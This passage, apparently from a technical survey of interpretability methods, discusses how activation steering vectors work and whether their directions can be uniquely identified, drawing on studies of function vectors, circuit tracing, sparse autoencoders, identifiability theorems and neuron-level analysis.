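The vectors also contained a signal for how surprising a structure was, given the verb. Editing this signal changed the model's later choices. But steering with the unedited vectors did not reproduce the usual effect of surprise, in which unexpected structures influence later sentences more strongly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the signal is present in the vectors but the model does not use it in ordinary steering.

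### Similar success from a different edit

Shih and colleagues also tried to change the hidden bit in Q₈ with a function vector, a steering vector built from the average outputs of the attention heads that most affect a task. It produced the intended next state on 64% of new items, not far below the register edit's 80%. Based on behavior alone, both edits might seem to change the same internal state.

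However, the cosine similarity between the two edits was only 0.254, and the function vector's edit was 2.19 times as large as the other. Between 6 and 13% of the squared length of the function vector's edit lay in the register's subspace, so the two methods do not make the same change at layer 12.

A cosine of 0.254 between the function vector and the register edit doesn't rule out that they work through a shared component. The function vector is 2.19 times as long, so it contains the register edit at about 0.56 times its full strength. Gao and colleagues found that a small component can produce most of a vector's effect. Removing the register component from the function vector and steering with the rest would show whether that component is responsible for the effect. Shih and colleagues also leave open the possibility that later layers convert the function vector into a change in the register.

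### Transplants, natural scale and equally long vectors

Ordinary language tasks have no written state to edit, so Shih and colleagues instead tested whether steering restores the activation the model has when it does the task unaided. The tasks were putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B.

Each prompt had ten examples followed by a new word. The correct prompts paired every example with its right answer, while the shuffled prompts mixed up the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Every edit changed the activation at the last token of a shuffled prompt, at block 7 in Qwen or block 8 in Llama.

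The table shows how much each edit favored the right answer over an alternative. A score of 1 is the gain from copying in the last token's activations from the correct prompt at this layer and every later one. This copying reproduces the correct prompt's next-token prediction, as whole-state patching at the readout does.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
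| Function vector at natural scale | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| This prompt's natural change, lengthened | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, lengthened | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The last four edits are as long as the full-strength function vector, which is 77 times the typical difference between the shuffled and correct activations in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Transplanting the correct activation had almost no effect, so the function vector can't be working by restoring the model's own activation at that token and layer.

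The failure at natural scale is weaker evidence than it seems, because a shorter vector should have a smaller effect anyway. Dividing Qwen's score of 0.544 by 77 gives 0.007, which matches the vector's score at natural scale.

The transplant is also limited in an important way, because the function vectors came from attention heads in later layers than the ones where the researchers added them. At block 7 or 8, the model may not yet have computed the task information at the last token, and the earlier tokens still carried the shuffled examples. A transplant just after those heads would be a fairer test of whether the vector resembles something the model computes. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the task information could lie at another position or layer, or be spread over several.

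With vectors this long, any push of the same size might work. In Llama, only the task's own function vector clearly helped. In Qwen, several other directions did about as well, including a function vector for a different task, although the random direction did worse. Equal-norm controls can therefore rule out an effect of size alone, as they did for the directions tried in Llama, but they may also show that many directions work.

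The researchers chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there. They warn against treating the contrast as a general difference between Qwen and Llama, since the task, layer and strength differed too.

Other vectors work at a scale much closer to that of the model's own activations. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) measured steering strength as a multiple of the average difference between two languages along one direction. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from Chinese toward English at twice this difference reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.3%. Steering from English toward Chinese at five times the difference brought the share to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length.

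*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) took the average difference between the activations of a fine-tuned Llama model and its base model, and added it to the base model without scaling it up. The base model then followed biasing cues in 87 to 88% of cases, compared with 17 to 18% with a random vector of similar length. Not all steering requires unusually large edits, so the natural scale is worth measuring for each vector.

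### Removing the vector later and changing the labels

A large initial edit might still produce a normal task state in later layers. If so, removing the edit after that state forms should leave the task-specific effect intact. Shih and colleagues tested this by adding function vectors at the usual layer and subtracting them at a later one, while keeping everything the layers in between had computed. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

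This is evidence against the vector being quickly converted into a self-sustaining state, but it doesn't show how the later layers use the vector. Comparison vectors also began to affect the answer at some of the depths tested, so it is hard to tell when a task-specific state might have formed.

The vector may instead make the model choose the right answer, whatever that is. The researchers tested this by swapping which of two arbitrary labels stood for the right answer. Without steering, the models usually followed the new assignment, but the swap did not reverse the effect of steering.

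Gao and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind. They built a steering vector from questions on social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". When they reassigned the letters so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", steering still shifted the scores toward the old letters by 3.00 and shifted them 0.33 away from the intended meaning. The small component mentioned earlier accounts for most of the shift toward the old letters.

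On another data set, about everyday moral judgments, the vector's effect followed the meaning of the answers rather than their labels. Because the result can vary, the test has to be repeated for each vector and task. It requires only new prompts, though, and can rule out the possibility that the vector merely promotes the answer labels used to build it.

### Leaving the model's usual activations

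A small edit can still produce an activation unlike any that ordinary text produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under fairly general assumptions, steering almost surely produces an activation that no prompt produces exactly. There are finitely many prompts up to any given length, so their activations are separate points in a continuous space, and a typical edit misses all of them. Requiring an exact match is too strict for a practical check, because even adding a millionth of a steering vector would fail.

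In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that edited activations were farther from natural activations than natural activations were from each other. This held for all three methods they tested, including mean-difference edits and DAS. An edit can produce an unnatural activation even when it only combines values from natural ones. For example, if the natural activations fill a disk of radius 1 centered at the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk.

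Such a departure is harmless for many claims if it lies along null directions, but it can be misleading if it activates a part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network to demonstrate this. Each of its three hidden units outputs zero unless its input is positive, and a positive total means class A. The mean difference between the classes is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

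| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) + v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) + v | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding v moves both class B inputs into class A. For one of them, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. For the other, it comes from unit 1, which a real class A input also uses. The same vector can therefore work through an ordinary pathway on one input and an artificial one on another, and the final classification doesn't show which one was used.

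Recording which units are active would reveal the difference. Grant and colleagues also suggest moving an edited activation to the nearest point between real class A activations. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total falls to 0, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural range. But the point is the average of the two real class A activations, and the network doesn't assign it to class A, so an activation between natural ones may be unnatural too.

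An edit's effect can also depend on context. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces class A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others, including contexts where no unedited input would be in that class. Testing the edit in only a few contexts could easily miss this.

Grant and colleagues have no general method for deciding which departures from natural activations are harmful. Staying close to natural activations makes an edit less likely to work through an artificial pathway, but it doesn't establish which part of the edit matters or whether the model uses that part for the concept in question.

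Researchers can also train an edit to match the model's own activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering, with a strength that varies by token, to match the activations that a written instruction produces. This rules out many edits that reproduce the instruction's effect on the output but not on the activations.

### Do different edits converge?

Two edits that start out different may have the same effect on later activations, as the code vectors did by layer 16. A comparison has to use the same layer for both. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between versions of a steering direction from different layers is typically about 0.5 when the layers are two apart, and almost as low as for random vectors when they are eight apart.

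Sinii and colleagues traced the effects of their math vectors through Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the final layer. Vectors added at different earlier layers produced average shifts there with pairwise cosines of at least 0.75. The shift from the vector added at the last layer had a cosine of about 0.21 with the others.

The agreement among the earlier vectors shows that their effects on the final activation are related. It is weaker evidence that they produce those effects through the same mechanism. Training rewarded all the vectors for the same correct answers, so we should expect some convergence near the output. Convergence soon after the edit would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism.

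### Which heads and feed-forward layers read the direction?

Circuit tracing is a way to find the connections that carry an edit's effect to the output. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used it to compare vectors that change how readily a model refuses requests. They ran the model on the same text with and without steering and used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributed to the difference. Then they kept the most important connections and set the others to their unsteered values. About 8 to 11% of the connections after the steered layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the logits.

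In two of the three models, a mean-difference vector and two trained vectors had pairwise cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. Each vector also worked through the circuits found for the others, whereas random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. This is good evidence against the three vectors working through separate mechanisms.

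The study covered only refusal, so the shared circuit could still be one that carries the effects of strong edits at that layer in general. A vector for an unrelated concept would be a useful comparison. The method also traces the difference that steering makes, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the directions of these vectors when it runs without steering.

The same study examined what attention heads do with the vectors. A head determines how strongly to attend to each earlier position and, separately, what information to copy from there. Holding the attention strengths at their unsteered values reduced steering performance by 9% on average, while holding the copied information fixed reduced it by 64%. Redirected attention therefore can't explain most of the steering effect, though it can explain much of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found with trained patches.

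Feed-forward layers matter too. Removing the vector from their inputs, while leaving it elsewhere, reduced performance by 45%.

Researchers can read some of this directly from the weights. Apart from a scaling factor, a head copies a linear function of its input, so multiplying the steering vector by the head's weights gives the vector's direct contribution to the head's output. Cheng and colleagues looked for the vocabulary tokens that each contribution favors. One head in Gemma 2 2B favored words similar to "forbidden" for all three vectors, even though one of the vectors gave no meaningful words when they examined it directly. Interpreting these tokens takes judgment, and they don't show how the head behaves in ordinary text.

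The vectors kept most of their effect with roughly 85 to 96% of their coordinates set to zero. The remaining coordinates overlapped between vectors more than expected by chance. This supports the idea that vectors with low cosine similarity can share a small part that produces most of their effect.

Similar behavior can also depend on different components. Sinii and colleagues studied a math vector at the second-to-last layer of two models. In Qwen, more than half of the vector's gain remained when it bypassed the attention heads, and adding the vector to the information copied by one head recovered the rest. In Llama, no single head accounted for the rest of the gain.

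Shih and colleagues found a similar contrast between their two state-tracking tasks. In Q₈, cutting one attention connection from the current bit to the next-state position removed 94% of the register edit's effect, while in D₈ it took four connections to remove 69%. With the Q₈ connection cut and no edit applied, predictions were still about 80% correct, so the model may also get the bit another way in ordinary runs.

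### Testing the checks on known mechanisms

Researchers can't tell how often these checks accept a wrong direction in a language model, because nobody knows the right direction in advance. They can measure this in networks with a known structure. Grant and colleagues created artificial activations in which two directions determined which of ten classes each example belonged to, and 16 other dimensions contained noise. They trained a small network to name the class, then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the two directions.

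One experiment compared the usual objective, which rewards the intended output, with one that instead kept each patched component close to those of natural activations with the same values. Interchange intervention accuracy was almost equal, at 99.7% and 99.9%, but the distance from natural activations was 0.032 with the usual objective and 0.007 with the other.

When the researchers learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another, the objective based on natural activations gave better results. Across 30 runs, distance from the natural activations accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. In this experiment, measuring that distance distinguished solutions with nearly the same behavioral results. However, the network was very simple, and the meaningful directions were built into its inputs.

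*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) applies a similar idea to circuits. It uses partly synthetic models with known computations, along with pretrained language models in which earlier work had identified a circuit. It can then test separately whether candidate circuits of equal size reproduce the model's answers on new prompts and whether they contain the right connections.

A correct result about one network may not apply to another with the same behavior. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), researchers trained 30 recurrent networks to track parity, which is whether a count is odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. In each network, they looked for the smallest group of hidden units that could transfer the parity from one run to another with more than 90% success. The group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

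The count also depends on the threshold. Between two training checkpoints of one network, the smallest group shrank from four units to three because a group of three passed the 90% mark. The network's accuracy on the task stayed at 100%.

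## Assumptions and extra data that make a direction recoverable

Comparing an edit with the model's own activations excludes many candidate directions, but several usually remain. Assumptions about how concepts and activations are related can exclude more, and some leave only one direction for each concept. The field of causal representation learning studies which assumptions are strong enough to do this.

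### Recovering hidden factors from mixtures

The field assumes that hidden factors c, such as the formality and sentiment of a text, produce the observations x through an unknown function g, so x = g(c). Researchers see only x and try to recover c. Joshi and colleagues' review of interpretability claims cites proofs by Hyvärinen and Pajunen and by Locatello and colleagues that this recovery is impossible without further structure.

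Suppose, for example, that two independent factors have normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread. A plot of one against the other is a round cloud. If we rotate the axes by any angle, we get two new factors that are also independent and normally distributed, so we cannot tell from the plot which axes were the original ones.

Independence helps if the factors are not normally distributed. Suppose each factor is either 1 or −1, so the points lie at the corners of a square. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the points are at (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). These coordinates are not independent, because one is zero whenever the other is not. Only the original axes give independent factors, although their order and signs remain unknown. Independent component analysis uses this principle to recover factors from linear mixtures, which works if at most one factor is normally distributed.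 Independence alone is not enough to recover factors from nonlinear mixtures.

Data from several environments can also help recover a direction. Suppose the round cloud comes from one collection of texts, and in a second collection the first factor varies twice as much while the second factor varies as before. The cloud then stretches along the first factor, which reveals both axes. If both factors varied twice as much, the cloud would stay round and the extra data would not reveal the axes. The researcher also has to assume that the factors affect activations in the same way in both collections.

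Independence is usually a poor assumption for language. For example, formal texts tend to be polite, a correlation that anyone with labeled texts can confirm. A method that looks for independent factors would then have to return something other than formality and politeness, such as formality and the part of politeness that formality does not predict. When concepts have no labels, researchers cannot check whether they are independent and can only assume it.

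### Two kinds of recovery

Theorems in this field establish that the factors can be recovered up to a stated ambiguity, and two kinds of ambiguity matter for steering. Suppose a change δ in the concepts changes the activation by Aδ, so that each column of the matrix A is the direction for one concept. A method learns a matrix Q that should match A.

- **Recovery up to a linear map** means that Q = AL, where L can be any invertible matrix.
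- **Recovery up to permutation and scaling** means that Q = ADP, where D multiplies each column by a nonzero number and P reorders the columns.

Suppose the two concepts from the earlier steering example, courtesy and the use of full forms instead of contractions, have directions a₁ = (2, 0, 1) and a₂ = (0, 1, 1). The table shows one possible result for each kind of recovery.

| Recovery | Learned vector | Effect of adding it |
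|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | 3a₂ = (0, 3, 3) | Full forms +3 |
| Permutation and scaling | −a₁ = (−2, 0, −1) | Courtesy −1 |
| Linear map | a₁ + a₂ = (2, 1, 2) | Courtesy +1, full forms +1 |
| Linear map | a₁ − a₂ = (2, −1, 0) | Courtesy +1, full forms −1 |

Both results fit the data perfectly, since half the sum of the last two vectors is a₁ and half their difference is a₂. But only recovery up to permutation and scaling gives a separate steering vector for each concept. The last two vectors determine the plane that contains the two directions, but not where in the plane they lie. Finding the directions would take more examples, such as pairs of texts that differ only in courtesy and pairs that differ only in full forms.

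### Sparse shift autoencoders

Such clean pairs are hard to collect. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that pairs differing in several unknown concepts can be enough. In one of their examples, two descriptions of a frame differ in color, texture and whether the frame is pretty or ugly, but both frames are round.

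The method works on the difference between the two activations. An encoder turns this difference into a short list of numbers, the code, and a decoder reconstructs the difference from it. Both the encoder and the decoder are linear apart from a constant. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of nonzero entries in the code at or below a limit β.

Without this sparsity condition, the theorem guarantees recovery only up to a linear map. If β equals the true average number of concepts that change and the assumptions below hold, adding the condition guarantees recovery up to permutation and scaling. The proof uses the fact that mixing the concepts makes the codes less sparse, which the table shows for three pairs of texts.

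| Change in (courtesy, full forms) | Code with a₁ and a₂ | Code with a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Average nonzero entries | 1.33 | 2 |

A limit of 1.33 therefore excludes the mixed vectors.

This works only if, for each concept, the pairs that hold it fixed together change all the other concepts. With two concepts, some pairs must change only courtesy and others only full forms. With three, no pair has to change just one concept, because every pair could change two at a time. If courtesy and full forms always changed together, by varying amounts, both sets of vectors would need two nonzero entries, and sparsity couldn't distinguish them. In their review, Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic.

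The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. Suppose instead that each concept is either on or off, so it always changes by 1 or −1. A pair that changes both concepts by 1 has the code (1, 1) with the true vectors but (1, 0) with the mixed ones. If 20% of pairs change only courtesy, 20% change only full forms and 60% change both, the codes average 1.6 nonzero entries with the true vectors and 1.4 with the mixed ones, so the sparsest solution is the wrong one. A change from English to French might be close to this on-or-off case.

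### What the experiments test

Joshi and colleagues trained these autoencoders on final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They measured recovery by the mean correlation between learned dimensions and concept labels, which is 1 when recovery is perfect up to permutation and scaling. For Gemma, the table compares these autoencoders with GemmaScope, a published set of ordinary sparse autoencoders, and with a linear probe trained on the labels.

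| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts, up to two change per pair | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

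The large lead on correlated concepts is the best evidence for the method. Ordinary sparse autoencoders that the researchers trained themselves scored only 0.50 to 0.55 on these concepts, so GemmaScope's more general training data can't fully explain the lead. On refusal, the lead of 0.01 is well within the reported variation of 0.04.

The language, gender and TruthfulQA data sets hardly test the theorem, because only one concept varies in each and there is no other to confuse it with. The two-concept data sets are much more informative, but they are small and partly artificial.

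The researchers also tested whether a vector for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, worked on words for household objects. It did, whereas vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. Such transfer is useful evidence because a vector that also contained something specific to occupations should do worse on household objects.

Better recovery did not always mean better steering. The theorem assumes that the code has exactly one entry per varying concept, but nobody knows how many concepts vary in ordinary text. When the researchers made the code longer than that, recovery scores fell substantially but steering accuracy rose.

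### Which of the assumptions researchers can check

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and a real model lets researchers test only some of them.

| Assumption | Available test | Likely error if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Activations depend linearly on concepts | Compare the same change in different texts, and check whether separate changes add up | A vector changes different concepts in different texts |
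| The varying concepts have linearly independent directions | No complete test without a full list of concepts | Several combinations of concepts explain the same change |
| Each concept sometimes stays fixed while the others change | Check labeled concepts only | One vector changes two concepts |
| Changes vary continuously in size | Plot the changes for labeled concepts | Sparsity favors sums or differences of concepts |
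| β equals the true average number of changes | Compare results for several values of β | Mixtures meet the condition if β is too high, and reconstruction suffers if it is too low |

The second assumption limits which data can be used, because it requires at least as many activation coordinates as varying concepts. A model like Gemma-2-2B has only a few thousand coordinates. Joshi and colleagues suggest pairing sentences from Wikipedia because such pairs are easy to collect, but randomly paired sentences can differ in almost any way, so the number of varying concepts may exceed the number of coordinates. Pairs from a narrower collection would be more likely to satisfy the assumption, although they would reveal fewer concepts.

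Even when every assumption holds, the theorem identifies only how activations move when a concept changes in the text. It does not establish whether later layers use that movement.

### What a model's predictions determine

The assumption of linearity has some theoretical support at the final layer. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under a mild condition, a single linear map relates the final activations of any two models that give the same probability to every next token after every text.

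The proof is short. Let f(x) be the final activation for text x, and let g(a) be the row for token a in the matrix that produces the logits. The softmax function gives

log [p(a|x) / p(b|x)] = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

The second model, with f′ and g′, has the same probabilities, so its right-hand side has the same value. Now choose as many pairs of tokens as the activation has coordinates. Put their row differences into the columns of a matrix E for the first model and E′ for the second. Then

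Eᵀf(x) = E′ᵀf′(x), and therefore f′(x) = (E′ᵀ)⁻¹Eᵀf(x)

The matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every text. Both E and E′ must be invertible, which requires enough tokens with sufficiently different rows. Anyone with the weights can check this. An activation with 4,096 coordinates needs at least 4,097 tokens, and modern vocabularies are much larger.

This is recovery up to a linear map, so a concept that is a linear function of the final activation in one model is also a linear function of it in every other model with the same predictions. The theorem doesn't give a separate vector for each concept. It is more useful for comparing models than for choosing a steering vector, because researchers who study one model already know its coordinates, as with the layer changes discussed earlier.

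*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to models with different numbers of coordinates and removed the condition on the rows. In general, the linear map relates only the parts of the activations that affect the predictions. Any other part can differ arbitrarily between equivalent models, like the null directions of a steering vector. If a linear property, such as whether a probe can detect the language of a text, depends only on the parts that affect the predictions, it holds in all equivalent models or in none.

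They also derive a behavioral test for one geometric property. Suppose the difference between the rows for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest", at least within the part that affects predictions. This is the case exactly when

log [p("easy"|x) / p("easiest"|x)] = β log [p("lucky"|x) / p("luckiest"|x)]

for every text x and some fixed nonzero β, here just a constant. So outputs can sometimes settle a question about internal directions, although only at the final layer and only if the researcher has exact probabilities.

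### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

No two separately trained models make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that two models can make almost identical predictions even when their activations are far from linearly related.

A small version of their construction has four tokens and two-dimensional activations. For each token, the table gives the final activation when that token is the right continuation. Each token's row in the logit matrix is ten times that activation.

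| Right token | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| D | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both models assign the correct token a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence between their predictions is only 0.00045. But the activations for A and C point in opposite directions in Model 1 and are at right angles in Model 2. Linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map can turn Model 1's activations into Model 2's. Making the rows longer brings the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero without changing the activations.

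The models assign different probabilities to wrong tokens. When A is right, Model 1 gives B a probability of about 1 in 22,000, while Model 2 gives it about 1 in 485 million. This difference would almost never show up in sampled text, but it is visible in log-probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance between models based on log-probabilities and proved that models close by this measure must have similar activations. They also trained image classifiers that performed similarly well but had substantially different activations, so the problem also occurs outside artificial constructions.

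Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The final activations were much more linearly related across models than the activations in three earlier layers. The theorem requires models with equal predictions, which these do not have, so the result only suggests that the theorem is a useful approximation at the final layer. The theorem gives no guarantee for the middle layers, where researchers usually steer, so a steering vector from one model may have no linear counterpart in another.

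### Sparse dictionaries and random seeds

An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions from individual activations rather than from differences between them. In theory, dictionary learning has a unique answer if the true directions are close to perpendicular and certain other conditions hold. Joshi and colleagues argue that near-perpendicular directions are unlikely in language models, where concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are correlated.

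Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0) for courtesy, (0, 1) for avoiding contractions and (1, 1) for legal language. A polite letter without contractions has the activation (1, 1). The sparsest description uses only the legal direction, even if the letter has nothing to do with the law. Researchers can measure the angles between directions in a learned dictionary, but those angles may differ from the ones between the true directions.

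Classical methods search for the best sparse description of each activation separately, but a sparse autoencoder's encoder usually computes all the entries in one linear step followed by a simple nonlinear function. O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2025 that such an encoder can't always find the best description, even when the correct dictionary is recoverable. Replacing the encoder with a search over the same dictionary would show how much this matters for a particular model.

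A practical way to test whether a direction is unique is to train the same autoencoder from several random starting points, or seeds, and match up the directions found in each run. Agreement is often poor: Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that only about 30% of the features in a large dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared between seeds. Anyone who calls a direction from one run "the model's formality feature" should therefore check whether it reappears in other runs.

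Two dictionary-learning runs can find different individual directions but span nearly the same space. For example, one run may have a single direction for formal letters, while another has separate directions for contracts and condolences. Disagreement about individual directions can therefore exaggerate the ambiguity. Comparing the spaces as well would distinguish these cases from ones in which the runs span substantially different spaces.

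Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a direction is correct either. In the example with on–off concepts, the sparsest vectors were sums and differences of the true ones, so training runs with different seeds could all converge on the same wrong vectors. Agreement may only mean that the training objective has a single best solution, much as with the DAS runs that converged on the direction with the largest effect.

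The sparse shift autoencoder paper uses agreement between seeds to choose its settings. It trains five copies with each setting, compares all ten pairs and prefers settings with a high median agreement. In the two data sets it plots, higher agreement usually went with better recovery of the labeled concepts. That is encouraging, but because the settings were chosen for high agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the chosen dictionary is right.

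### Neurons as ready-made coordinates

A transformer's feed-forward layers have coordinates that don't depend on a second training run. Each layer computes thousands of numbers, called neurons, and applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. It then multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's fixed output vector and adds the results to the residual stream. An arbitrary rotation of the neurons would change what the nonlinear function does, so the computation singles out these axes, though they may not each correspond to a concept.

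For years, most researchers thought individual neurons did not represent single concepts, because many neurons respond to apparently unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping their representations.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Cammarata published in October 2026, disputes this. It treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

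These figures depend on what counts as one job. In one example from the essay, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" learned during training to detect "diy", and then also "do it yourself". Someone who knows this history may count one job that has grown, while someone who sees only the final neuron may count two. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage also depends on how many weak activations one includes.

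Descriptions are more convincing if they predict something new. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a judge model distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since random text is often unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they switched neurons off and replaced their values with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in their setup. They still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

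In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. A description based only on inputs would miss this shared effect.

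A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This does not rule out neurons that contribute different concepts on different occasions. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, which suggests that the meaning of a steering direction depends less on the layer than many researchers had assumed.

### From neurons back to steering vectors

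Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, many of them could be involved in a single prediction. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied has separate groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

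These counts suggest that a full explanation of one prediction may involve far more neurons than a person could check, though they are consistent with individual neurons being readable. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

A steering vector raises a further difficulty because researchers usually add it to the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. A feed-forward layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons but writes to only 4,096 coordinates. If the neurons' output vectors span the residual stream, any steering vector can be written as a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways, which form a 10,240-dimensional family. In an ordinary run, the neurons' actual values determine which weights are right, but a vector added from outside has no such values.

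The residual stream may also store concepts differently from MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs more compression and partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, successfully labeling neurons would not show that a formality direction in the residual stream is free of other concepts.

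Researchers can avoid the decomposition problem by starting from a neuron and steering with its output vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, and found that these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The model adds the same vector in ordinary runs whenever the neuron fires, so the edit has a known counterpart. The neuron's usual activation values also provide a natural scale for the edit.

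The neuron may still play little part in the behavior when nobody steers the model. A researcher could test this by switching it off while the model writes formal text. But if this had no effect, the result would be hard to interpret, because other neurons may contribute the same thing. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

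## Which claims need a unique direction

A researcher can know a good deal about a formality vector v without knowing which direction the model uses for formality. Papers on steering make at least four kinds of claim about such vectors, and Dufour and Hsiao's rule for identification separates them. Under this rule, the evidence settles a claim only if the claim is true of every vector equivalent to v or false of all of them.

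| Claim | Content | Same answer for every vector with the same measured effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Adding v made replies more formal on the prompts tested | Yes |
| Generalization | Adding v will make replies more formal on new prompts | Not always |
| Detection | Activations extend further along v when a text is formal | Not always |
| Representation | v is how the model represents formality | No |

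### Steering on old and new prompts

The effect claim doesn't need a unique direction, because two steering vectors count as equivalent when they have the same effect on the tested prompts. If v + v₀ makes replies just as formal as v does, it is still true that v made them formal.

Whether the effect carries over to new prompts can depend on which vector produced it. In the toy model, v = (3, 1, 0) and w = (0, 1, 0) both widened the gap between "Regards" and "Cheers" by 5 per unit of strength, because only the second coordinate affected the gap in e-mails. Suppose that in text messages each unit of the first coordinate also narrows the gap by 2. Then, per unit of strength, w still widens the gap by 5 in text messages, but v narrows it by 1. An experiment that measured only this gap in e-mails could not have distinguished the two vectors.

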